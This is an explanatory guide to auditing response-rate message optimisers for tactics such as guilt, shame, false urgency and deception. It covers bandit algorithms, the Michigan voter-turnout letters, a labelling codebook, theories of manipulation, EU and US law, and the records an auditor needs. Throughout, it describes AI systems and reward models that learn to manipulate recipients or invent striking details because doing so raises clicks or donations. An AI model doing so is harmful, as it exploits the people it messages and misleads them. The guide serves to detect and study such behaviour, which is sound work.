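# Auditing message systems optimised for response rates: how to find manipulative tactics nobody asked for

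## How a message optimiser comes to use shame or fear without being told to

Message optimisation means letting software decide which notification, email, advert or chat reply a person receives, and when. App companies use it to bring people back, charities to raise money and political campaigns to get voters to the polls. The software follows a learned or written rule called the *message policy*. This policy is often optimised for a *response-rate objective*, which measures only whether the recipient acted by opening, clicking, replying, paying or returning.

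A message can raise the response rate by bringing useful news, thanking the reader, setting a deadline or making the reader feel guilty. Each of these ways of seeking a response is a *tactic*. Under a response-rate objective, a click from a frightened reader counts the same as a click from a grateful one. If frightening messages get more clicks, software that learns from clicks will send more of them, whether or not anyone at the organisation wanted that.

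### Three kinds of system

Message optimisers differ in how much of the text a person wrote beforehand. The simplest ones choose from a library of templates, which are finished messages with blanks for a name or a product. The language-learning app Duolingo chooses its practice reminders this way, and video platforms use templates to announce new videos from creators a user follows. An auditor can usually read the whole library.

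Other systems assemble the message from parts. In *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, Kumar, Li and colleagues describe a text-message programme they built with the non-profit Mental Health America and ran with 1,100 users. Each message could include or omit a reason for trying a psychological exercise, include or omit a link, and use one of four types of interaction. The software chose each part separately, giving 16 possible versions. Such messages are harder to audit because a tactic can arise from the combination alone. A line about the reader's last gift and a line about a school that will soon close are each harmless, but side by side they can read as an accusation.

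In the newest systems, a language model writes the message. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou runs for hundreds of millions of users. People can write only a few thousand notifications a day, while users upload hundreds of millions of videos or more. So one model turns each video into a written description, and another uses it to write several candidate notifications in set styles, including suspense, emotion and practical advice. A *reward model*, trained on past responses to predict how well a new message will do, then chooses among them. To train it, the company sent different notifications for the same video to small shares of its traffic and recorded which drew the higher click rate. In offline tests, the reward model picked the better of a pair about 74% of the time. Once the system was live, its notifications had a click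 rate 14% higher than the machine-written ones they replaced.

Meta goes further with its advert writer. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the company uses a reward model to retrain the language model itself, so its output drifts towards text that performs well.

### An invented charity

The later steps use the example of a made-up charity, and all its figures are invented. It sends 1,000,000 donation reminders a month and chooses each one from 12 templates that its staff wrote. Three of the templates use guilt, and one of these contains the lines "She waited for your gift. It never came." Nobody at the charity labelled the three as guilt messages, and the database lists them as templates 4, 7 and 11, alongside a thank-you note, a progress report and an offer to match gifts.

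The software records a 1 when the recipient donates and a 0 otherwise. It chooses the template for 95% of sends based on what it has learned so far, and for the other 5% it picks one of the 12 templates at random, with equal probability. These 50,000 sends a month are the charity's *random traffic*. Each template gets about 4,170 of them, and the three guilt templates together get 12,500, or a quarter. Guilt templates would make up the same share of all sends if the software had learned nothing.

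### How a bandit learns

The charity's software is a *bandit*, an algorithm that tries several options, records which get responses, and uses the more successful ones more often. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) starts with a gambler at a machine with several levers, or *arms*, who does not know how often each one pays. In a message system, an arm is usually a template. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far earns money now, while trying the others may uncover a better one.

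A greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the best record so far, can get stuck. In one of the tutorial's examples, the first arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and a new third arm in two of five. A greedy algorithm would stay with the first arm more or less for good, although five tries are too few to judge the third. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, would choose the third arm about 18% of the time, which is the probability that it is the best arm given the evidence so far, and would almost never choose the second.

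The method keeps two numbers for each arm, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Its average is α/(α+β), and it narrows as the counts grow. Take two of the invented charity's templates at some point early in the month. Template 2, a thank-you note, has brought 40 donations from 1,000 sends, and template 7, a guilt message, has brought 5 from 100. The next reminder then goes out as follows, leaving the other ten templates aside:

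1. The software looks up the counts. Template 2 stands at (41, 961), an average of 4.1%. Template 7 stands at (6, 96), an average of 5.9%, with a much wider curve.
2. It draws one random rate from each curve. Say the draws are 4.3% for template 2 and 5.1% for template 7.
3. It sends the template with the higher draw, here template 7.
4. It waits for the result r, which is 1 for a donation and 0 for none, and replaces (α, β) with (α + r, β + 1 − r). A donation moves template 7 to (7, 96), an average of 6.8%. No donation moves it to (6, 97), an average of 5.8%. Template 2 keeps its old counts.
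5. It repeats all this for the next supporter.

If guilt brings in more donations, the curve for template 7 will narrow around a higher rate than the others and produce the highest draw nearly every time. The software never reads the message. The pseudo-code that Russo and colleagues print needs only arm numbers, two counts for each arm and a result. The exploration that makes the method efficient also gives every tactic in the library a proper trial, including one that a careful fundraiser would not have used.

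A *contextual bandit* also uses facts about the recipient, so it can choose different arms for different people. In the mental health programme, these facts included reported mood and energy, a score on a scale of psychological distress, and whether the user had been active in the last 48 hours. The extra information can improve results considerably. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) compared two learned policies for choosing which of four charities to present. The best policy without context presented Greenpeace to everyone and had an estimated value of 4.687 on the study's outcome measure. The policy that chose a charity for each person had an estimated value of 5.653, about a fifth more. If some of the arms are guilt messages, a gain like this can come from learning which people give in to guilt.

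A bandit chooses each message separately. *Reinforcement learning*, the wider family that includes bandits, can also learn sequences. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) describes its parts for a social network: the state, which is what is on the screen and what the system estimates about the user; the actions, which are the pieces of content it can show; the reward, which may come late; and the policy, which links states to actions. Because the reward may come late, a message that brings no reward today can still be worth sending if it makes the person more responsive tomorrow. In the paper's hypothetical example, an algorithm that sells energy drinks could advertise to tired students, but over a longer period it might do better by showing content that keeps students awake.

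Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, make the related statistical argument that a platform can reduce its prediction errors by pushing people's behaviour towards its predictions. Both papers' arguments are based on how the algorithms work, and neither paper documents a platform that does this. They therefore show that it can happen, but not how often it does.

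### The Michigan letters

An experiment with paper letters, which used no learning algorithm, illustrates why an optimiser would settle on shame. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports on 180,002 households taken from Michigan's voter list before the state's August 2006 primary election. The researchers sorted the households by postal route into groups of 18. Within each group, they randomly assigned two households to each of four letters and ten to no letter. About 20,000 households therefore received each version, 11 days before the vote, and 99,999 received nothing. The researchers excluded people who had not voted in the 2004 general election, so the results concern people with at least some habit of voting.

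All four letters urged the reader to vote as a civic duty, and each successive version added more pressure. The researchers then checked public records to see who had voted.

| Letter | What the household received | Turnout | Gain over no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | The reminder alone | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Hawthorne | The reminder and a notice that researchers would study the household's turnout | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
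| Self | The reminder, the household's own voting record and a promise to send an updated chart after the election | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Neighbors | The same, with the voting records of people living nearby | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

The Neighbors letter worked by threatening exposure, and was about equally effective on regular and occasional voters. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, because earlier psychology research had mixed results. Heavy-handed appeals sometimes backfire, and in one case telling people not to litter had produced more litter. Green had expected the letter to gain about 2.5 points, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Keeping up with the Joneses, at the polls*. An optimiser can settle such a question without a theory, by sending the letter and counting the responses.

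The experiment kept the odds of each letter the same throughout, so the following illustrates what a bandit would do with these five arms and turnout as its reward. With about 20,000 households receiving each letter, the beta curves for Self and Neighbors would hardly overlap, and Neighbors would have the highest value in practically every draw. A real bandit would have to learn over several elections, because turnout is known only after the vote. The effect might also fade as people got used to such letters, a question Gerber and colleagues left open.

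Later researchers came close to running this illustration. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) applied two learning algorithms to the Michigan data, with turnout as the reward and ten facts about each voter, such as age, household size and past voting. Always sending Neighbors was the best fixed rule. The stronger algorithm beat always sending Civic Duty by about 6 percentage points, but it beat always sending Neighbors by only 0.04 of a point, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. One decision tree it produced did use gentler letters for some voters. It sent a milder letter to voters aged 24 or under who had voted in the 2000 primary, and the Self letter to people in households of four or more who had skipped that primary. The paper suggests that in a large household, seeing everyone's record creates enough pressure by itself.

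Measuring turnout missed the letters' other effects on recipients. Gerber and colleagues report that many recipients of the Neighbors letter called the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) adds that mailers of this type led some recipients to complain to the Secretary of State's office or the local election registrar. A bandit with turnout as its reward would register none of these complaints and would count anyone who complained but voted as a success.

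Counting the campaign's expenses would not have changed the choice either. Every letter cost 30 cents to print and post, so the most effective one, Neighbors, was also the cheapest per extra vote, at $1.93. Self cost $3.24 per extra vote, and door-to-door canvassing roughly $20. Yet when *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) treats the letters as a bandit's actions, it uses expenses as the cost and simulates printing prices that vary between cities.

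*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) does account for the recipient, by subtracting a "social cost" from the reward that rises from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for Neighbors. The paper treats it as obvious that Neighbors would otherwise produce the highest turnout, because it applies the most social pressure. Nobody measured these costs. They follow the average turnout under each option, so they roughly cancel each letter's success and make the data a harder test for the algorithm. Neighbors lost its automatic lead only because people anticipated the problem and wrote a penalty by hand.

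### Two ways a tactic gets in

In Michigan, a person knowingly wrote the shaming letter as one of several options. People also wrote templates 4, 7 and 11 at the invented charity, though they may not have noticed what they were doing. A copywriter who needs 12 different reminders will appeal to different feelings, and fundraisers have long used guilt. The optimiser then sends more of the reminders that bring in the most donations. Guilt can come to make up half or most of what supporters receive without anyone at the charity deciding that it should, because one person wrote a few strong reminders for variety and another told the software to maximise donations.

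People have done the same by hand. Albanie and colleagues describe companies that sought advertising revenue during the 2016 US presidential election, found by trial and error that fake political news drew the most clicks, and made as much of it as they could.

A language model that writes messages can introduce a tactic no employee wrote, because it was trained on a great deal of human persuasion and will sometimes produce a line that provokes guilt or alarm. If that line gets more responses than other messages, the next round of selection or training makes similar lines more common. This can happen at several points in Kuaishou's system, even though the company does not use reinforcement learning on the model that writes the notifications. The company keeps only past notifications with a click rate above 0.6% as training examples and gives more weight to those with higher click rates. A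 reward model then picks the candidate it predicts is most likely to win on clicks. The company also discards training examples that drew many negative reactions or very short views, which offers some protection. The reward model has no such check, because it learns from click rate alone.

Bie and colleagues stopped there because clicks on notifications depend heavily on striking details, such as the name of a pop idol or a specific number. They argue that reinforcement learning could have amplified this and led the model to invent details that the video did not contain. Their concern is accuracy, but the same mechanism would also work on hints that a friend is upset or that the reader is about to lose something.

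Meta's engineers saw a mild case of this when a model they were training to write adverts tended towards longer text. They were able to correct it with a penalty for length, partly because length is easy to count. To penalise appeals to guilt, somebody would first have to build a way to measure them.

A system that assembles messages from parts can come to use shame or fear in two ways. People write the parts, so one of them can write a line that makes readers feel guilty. The software can also combine parts to produce an effect that no writer intended.

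### Why the objective and the code reveal neither

An auditor who saw only the invented charity's objective and source code could not tell that it used guilt. The objective is to maximise donations per reminder, which any fundraiser would accept, and the code is a version of the five steps above: look up the counts, draw, send, record, repeat. If the charity had replaced its three guilt templates with three cheerful ones before the launch, it would have treated its supporters quite differently with the same objective and the same code. The difference lies in the wording of the templates and in how people react to it.

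The learned numbers help only a little. They might show that the optimiser now picks template 7 most of the time, but not how template 7 is worded. Somebody has to read the text and recognise that it uses guilt, even though colleagues approved it months ago as a strong reminder.

An auditor has even less to read when the system is a language model. Kuaishou's writer has about 8 billion parameters, and no single one of them stands for alarm or shame. Its reward model takes in two notifications and outputs only the probability that one will draw a higher click rate than the other. Albanie and colleagues made this difficulty central to their argument in 2017. They argued that an operator can end up running a manipulative strategy without intending to, and that the deep networks that would carry such a strategy are hard for people to interpret. Design documents may offer a hint. Kuaishou's list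 of styles names suspense and emotion, but "emotion" can cover delight at a reunion as well as dread of missing one. To find out which kind users receive, an auditor needs the messages that were sent and a record of who got them.

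## Deciding which tactics count as exploitative

An auditor should decide which tactics count as exploitative before reading the messages. Staff who know that a template raises the most money will be tempted to call its wording "heartfelt", and an auditor who expects to find manipulation may see it in an ordinary thank-you note. Both biases are easier to spot if the auditor has written and dated the criteria beforehand.

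The standard takes the form of a *codebook*: written definitions and examples by which people or models label the tactics in messages. The work goes in this order:

1. The auditor drafts a definition of each tactic, with an example that counts and a near miss that does not.
2. Two people separately label some messages from outside the audit, such as reminders from earlier years.
3. They compare labels, discuss each disagreement and rewrite the definitions that caused it. They repeat this with fresh messages until they mostly agree.
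4. The auditor dates the codebook and stops changing it. If a tactic nobody had thought of turns up later, it goes into a new version and the labellers go through all the messages again.
5. The labellers read the messages under audit in random order, without knowing how often the software sent each one or how many people responded.

Labellers need to see the whole message as it reached the recipient, including the subject line and the filled-in template fields. They also need some facts about the campaign, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a deadline is real.

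### Six tactics and their near misses

The codebook below covers six tactics, and all its example messages are invented. A label only marks a message as suspect, so the auditor still has to measure whether the message gained responses at the recipients' expense.

| Tactic | The label applies when a message... | Example | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | blames readers for harm they did not cause, or makes a lapse seem worse than it was | "She waited for your gift. It never came." | "The school still needs 40 desks. Could you help?" |
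| Shame | condemns the reader's character | "Only a selfish person could ignore this." | "Your monthly gift stopped in March. Would you like to restart it?" |
| Fear | threatens a harm that is invented, exaggerated or unrelated to the request | "Your family is in danger. Open now," from an alarm company with nothing to report | "Some inhalers from your batch release no medicine. Ask your pharmacist for a new one," when this is true |
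| False urgency | invents a deadline or a shortage | "We can double your gift only until midnight," when the offer runs all month | The same sentence, when the offer does end at midnight |
| Social pressure | threatens the reader's standing with other people | "We will tell your neighbours who gave and who did not." | "312 people in your town gave last month," when this is true |
| Deception | creates a false belief that could affect the reader's decision | The subject line "Your receipt" on a message that contains only an appeal | "Maria, whose name we have changed, started school this year." |

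Guilt is about what a person did, and shame is about what kind of person they are. Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes how the communication scientist Monique Turner compared the two in adverts for STD tests. Each advert asked a multiple-choice question about who or what would give a partner an STD. The answers included "someone with forgetful behavior" in the guilt version and "a selfish person" in the shame version. People who read the shame version were more likely to feel angry and manipulated than those who read the guilt version, which is a good reason to label guilt and shame separately.

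Under the definition of social pressure, the Neighbors letter from Michigan clearly counts and the Civic Duty letter does not. The Self letter is harder to classify, because it exposed each person's voting record only to the rest of the household. The codebook needs to define whether family members count as "other people". Comparison without exposure falls just outside the definition. In a New York study that Scientific American also describes, signs in one apartment building singled out no one but compared the building's recycling with that of the building next door. Residents there recycled more than those whose signs compared their building only with its own past.

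A message can deceive without saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. Similarly, a notification that "Sarah has just joined" may be true but mislead a reader who assumes Sarah is a friend when she is a stranger. Labellers should therefore consider what an ordinary reader would believe after reading the message, as well as whether each sentence is accurate.

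### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The differences matter to an auditor because some accounts assume that the manipulator has a mind, which a bandit algorithm does not.

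Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow if taken literally. It would clearly cover subliminal advertising, if that worked, but almost nothing in the codebook, because people who donate out of guilt still think about whether to donate. If the definition covers every influence that isn't strictly rational, it is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview.

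*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more precisely, as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and cannot easily notice it. An open guilt trip does not qualify, and Susser and colleagues suspect that it is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. Template 7 appeals to guilt openly, but its recipients cannot see that software chose it because it had worked on others, so the selection may still be covert. The definition also requires intention, so it excludes an optimiser whose operator never knew what it was sending.

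On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or more guilt than the facts warrant. This fits deception, false urgency and most guilt messages. Supporters of the account disagree about who decides what is faulty. Robert Noggle's 1996 version relied on the influencer's own view, so it can't be applied to a bandit algorithm, which has no views. Others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, which works even when a message has no author. By that standard, a donor's belief that an offer ends tonight is faulty if the offer doesn't end tonight. The codebook uses the objective standard.

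Some philosophers count pressure as well as trickery as manipulation, because nagging and peer pressure can manipulate people without tricking them. Pressure makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that it amounts to coercion. In one example from the literature, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. An auditor can often find the unpleasant consequence in the message itself, whatever the sender intended, although some versions of the account require the pressure to be deliberate. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. On this account, tricked people adopt a faulty state of mind, while pressured people act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful for the Michigan letters, since somebody who votes to avoid embarrassment in front of the neighbours may be acting sensibly.

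The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a system almost identical to the one in this audit, an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour. One answer is that the algorithm can manipulate people without intending to, and another is that it does not manipulate them because it has no intentions. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence that disregards whether it gives people good reasons to act, which closely fits optimising for response rates. His definition helps an auditor judge how careless the operator was, but it gives a labeller little help in deciding whether a particular sentence is manipulative.

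### Four criteria for a system without an author

Carroll and colleagues wrote about systems that may manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe four criteria that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. An auditor can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. At the invented charity, template 7 makes some readers feel guilty, guilt leads some of them to donate, and each donation earns a reward, so the software has an incentive to make readers feel guilty. The software may not act on this incentive, because it may have too little data or have settled on another template.

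A system has *intent* here if it reasons or plans about how a behaviour will affect its objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is not a claim about machine minds. One test they review treats an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives and expected it to do at least as well as any of them. The charity's bandit roughly passes when it picks template 7 over 11 others because of that template's record. A second test also requires the system to foresee the result. The bandit predicts donations but has no variable that represents guilt, so under this test it does not intend to make people feel guilty.

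Without a test for intent, the guilt messages in the charity's random traffic would count as manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues think it too lax to count such accidents. An auditor can avoid this problem by judging the pattern over many messages. If guilt is much more common in the messages the software chose than in those it sent at random, chance is a poor explanation, and the auditor doesn't have to decide what a bandit can intend.

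*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Surveys measure it poorly, because respondents may misunderstand the system, and asking whether they were aware can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear which kind of ignorance matters: not knowing that software chose the message, or not knowing how it learned to choose.

Showing *harm* requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared without the messages, because people change even when they receive none. Whether a given change is bad can also be a political question. An auditor cannot infer harm from the label "manipulative" alone. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that manipulation does not automatically take away a person's autonomy, and that anyone who says it did needs empirical evidence.

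Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition, and an audit can proceed without one. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of an influence that draws the complaint, then asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. The auditor follows this approach by using the codebook to record falsehoods, unwarranted blame and threats, and reports the evidence on incentives, covertness and harm separately.

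### When guilt or fear is fair

Some appeals to guilt and fear do good. In 2016 the drug company Merck advertised its vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The advert showed a woman with the cancer, then showed her as a child asking whether her parents had known about the vaccine. Many people objected, but the risk was real and parents could do something about it. According to Scientific American, HPV vaccine campaigns over 20 years contributed to an 88% fall in infections among teenage girls. The communication scientist Wei Peng analysed 26 studies and found that guilt appeals work as long as they do not make people feel responsible for the bad situation. Making somebody feel guilty may also not be manipulation at all if they are about to do something seriously wrong.

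The Michigan results are a reason not to count on an optimiser to drop template 7 by itself, since the letter that applied the most pressure also had the largest effect. If Peng's finding held everywhere, the optimiser might drop the template because it blames the reader.

The main reply is that a good public-health message depends on a person checking that the warning is true and that the audience can act on it. A response-rate optimiser checks neither, so it would send "She waited for your gift" to a supporter who lost their job last week as readily as to one who had broken a promise. A high response rate doesn't justify a message either, because the software selects messages for that rate. Manipulation remains open to objection even when its purpose is good. Many philosophers would accept manipulating a friend to stop her returning to an abusive partner, but would still think it better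 to help her without manipulation if possible.

The codebook's definitions of guilt and fear depend on whether the feeling is warranted, which can vary between recipients. Merck's advert gives fair warning to parents who can still have a child vaccinated, but it would be cruel to send it to parents whose daughter developed cancer before the vaccine existed. The guilt in Template 7 is unwarranted for anyone who never promised to give, because no girl was waiting for their gift. Some labellers may feel that the blame is still fair because everyone has a duty to relieve suffering. The codebook should settle this in advance, for example by stating that another person's need does not by itself justify blaming the reader.

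### The law in late 2026

The main legal tests in the European Union and the United States do not require proof that anyone intended to manipulate.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Must there be intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Applies since February 2025 | AI that distorts behaviour through manipulative techniques or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm | No, the effect is enough |
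| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Applies since February 2024 | Online platforms whose interfaces deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair free and informed decisions | No |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices towards consumers | Generally no |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force | Unfair or deceptive practices in commerce | No |
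| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal of 11 November 2026 | Among other things, interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | No, on the proposed wording |

The AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate in training although nobody wanted it to. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the word "purposefully" might seem to require intent. For most messages, the bigger obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. Prompting a €20 donation through guilt would rarely meet it, but leading someone in debt to give away their rent money might.

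Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is narrower. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article binds only online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. The Digital Services Act's preamble refers to practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". A social network's notifications might therefore come under the article, but the invented charity's emails would not, because the charity does not run a platform.

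The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair. It bans traders from falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to rush a decision. It also bans them from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy, even if this is true. The second ban shows that a law can define one kind of guilt appeal precisely enough to prohibit it. A charity that only asks for donations may well fall outside the directive, which concerns the sale and supply of products.

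The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the directive with a regulation that keeps its substance, including the list. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out. This would make it easier to challenge a notification whose only purpose is to bring people back to an app.

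The proposal would add ten deceptive designs to the list. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications among them, and *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the plan covers false claims that a product is nearly sold out. In February, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) had also called for a ban on "emotionally manipulative framing". A regulator can check a stock level much more easily than it can decide whether a true sentence puts unfair pressure on its reader.

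US federal law has separate tests for deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Carroll and colleagues note that most state and federal law on deceptive practices does not require intent, although courts still treat it as important evidence. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The commission has little power over genuine charities, so regulating them falls mostly to the states.

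An auditor who used these laws as a codebook would catch most deception and false urgency but miss many of the appeals to guilt and shame. The codebook therefore has to be stricter than the law, and the audit report should list illegal messages separately from those that only break the organisation's own standard.

### Checking that labellers agree

If two careful people cannot agree on which messages use guilt, a count of guilt messages means little. The simplest check is the percentage of messages on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

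κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two labellers at the invented charity test the guilt definition on 200 old reminders:

| | B: guilt | B: not guilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: guilt | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: not guilt | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Labellers A and B both choose "guilt" for 40 of the 200 messages and "not guilt" for 130, so they agree on 170, or 85%. A chooses "guilt" for 25% of messages and B for 30%. If they applied the label at random at those rates, both would choose "guilt" for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of messages and "not guilt" for 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%, and Cohen's κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

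This is "substantial" agreement on a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, though they admitted that its cut-offs were arbitrary. With only 200 messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.75. The 30 disagreements are more useful than the score. B alone applied the label to 20 messages and A alone to 10, so B seems to read the definition more broadly. Perhaps B counts any photograph of a sad child as guilt. The labellers should add a rule for such photographs and test it on new messages, because agreement on the old ones would partly reflect their discussion.

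High agreement can be misleading when a tactic is rare. Suppose each labeller finds shame in two of the 200 messages, with no overlap. They agree on 98% of messages, but kappa is about −0.01 because they never agree that a message uses shame. The auditor should calculate kappa separately for each tactic and add enough likely examples of rare tactics to the trial set to test agreement on them.

Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two fundraisers who have written guilt messages for years may agree that an exploitative template is harmless. It helps to include labellers who resemble the recipients and have never worked on the campaign.

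### Using a language model as a labeller

Two people can read the charity's 12 templates in an afternoon, but when a language model writes new text for every recipient, the auditor will probably need another model to do most of the labelling. The auditor gives this second model the finished codebook and the same campaign facts that human labellers would get, then tests it on messages whose labels the human labellers have already settled. None of these test messages should appear as examples in its instructions.

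Overall accuracy can hide failure here too, since a model that never found shame would be right about nearly every message. *Precision*, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and *recall*, the share of true cases that it finds, are more informative. Say people found guilt in 60 of 300 randomly chosen messages. The model labels 66 as guilt, and 48 of those are correct. Its precision is 48/66, or 73%, and its recall is 48/60, or 80%. Its estimate of the share of messages using guilt, 22%, is close to the true 20% only because its 18 false alarms more than offset the 12 cases it missed.

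The test set should include pairs of near misses, such as the midnight offer with a real deadline and the same offer with an invented one. If the model gives both the same label, it is not using the campaign facts. The auditor should run the test separately on random traffic and on messages the software chose, and for each language in use. If the model misses guilt more often in one of these groups than in another, it can create a false difference between them or hide a real one. The auditor should also record the exact model version and instructions, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

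A model that passes can become less reliable as the message policy keeps learning. Suppose it detects guilt in "It never came" but misses it in the less obvious "We kept her chair empty". If the second line gets more donations, the optimiser will send it more often, and the measured share of guilt will fall even though supporters receive as much of it as before. People should therefore label a fresh random sample every month, including messages the model didn't flag.

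## Getting the evidence, from company records or from outside

Once the codebook is finished, the auditor needs messages to label and facts about how the software chose them. A company that cooperates can supply both from its records. Without its help, the auditor has to collect messages by signing up for them or asking recipients to share theirs. Messages collected this way can show which tactics a sender uses, but rarely why it uses them.

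### Eight records to ask for

The auditor should first ask the company to stop deleting logs, because companies often keep detailed records of individual messages for only a few months to save space. Summaries are a poor substitute. A monthly chart of click rates, for instance, doesn't show what the messages said or who received them.

| Record | What to ask for | What the auditor cannot do without it |
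|---|---|---|
| Message text | Every message as the recipient saw it, with its subject line, images and filled-in fields | Label tactics |
| Options not sent | Every template or machine-written draft the software could have chosen instead | Tell whether the software favoured a tactic or had nothing else to send |
| Propensities | The probability with which the policy chose each message, recorded at the time | Estimate reliably how a different policy would have done with the same people |
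| Eligibility rules | Who could receive which message and when, with the date of each change | Separate what the software learned from what staff decided |
| Reward definition | What counted as a success and over what period, with the date of each change | Connect the rise of a tactic with a change in the goal |
| Model versions | Dated copies of the policy, the reward model, the writing model and its instructions | Find out which update brought a tactic in, or run an old version again |
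| Random traffic | Which messages the software picked by chance, and how it did so | Compare what the software learned to send with what it would send by chance |
| Unsubscribes and complaints | Each one, with its date and the messages that came before it | Weigh the responses against their cost to recipients |

A good log ties most of these together. At the invented charity, the entry for one reminder might look like this:

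| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Supporter 48213, a code that replaces the name |
| Sent | 3 March, 18:02 |
| Eligible templates | All 12 |
| Template sent | 7, in the wording of 14 January |
| Policy version | 31 |
| Propensity | 0.574 |
| Donated within seven days | Yes |
| Unsubscribed or complained | Unsubscribed on 9 March |

The charity's software counts this reminder as a success, although the supporter left six days later.

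The propensity takes some work to record. Here the learned policy, which handles 95% of reminders, had a 60% chance of picking template 7. The random draw, which handles the other 5%, had a one in 12 chance of picking it, so the propensity is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 1/12 = 0.574. Thompson sampling never calculates the 60%, but engineers can estimate it by rerunning the policy's draw 10,000 times with the same counts and recording how often each template wins. If they never did this, the auditor can do it afterwards, but only if the company kept the counts and eligibility rules as they stood at each send.

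The log needs to include the date of each template's wording because staff can rewrite a template without changing its number. If somebody softens template 7 in May, an auditor who reads only the current library will label the guilt messages sent from January to April as harmless.

When a language model writes the messages, the options not sent are the drafts that the reward model rejected. Suppose the language model writes four notifications for each video, and users mostly receive alarming ones. If only one draft in four is alarming, the reward model is selecting it. If all four are alarming, the auditor should look at the writing model and its instructions. The notifications users received would look the same in both cases.

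An eligibility rule can easily be mistaken for something the software learned. The charity's bandit, for example, uses no facts about its recipients. If supporters who have stopped giving receive template 7 three times as often as regular donors, the cause may therefore be a fundraiser's old rule that regular donors should rarely get that template.

Companies also break eligibility rules. Australians can bar themselves from online and phone betting through BetStop, a national register. Tupikova (2026), in *Dabble Pays AU$1.07m After Marketing to 165 Australians Who Had Self-Excluded*, reports that the betting app Dabble left 157 registered accounts open and sent 839 messages to people who had excluded themselves. An auditor with the send log and the register could find such messages without reading their text.

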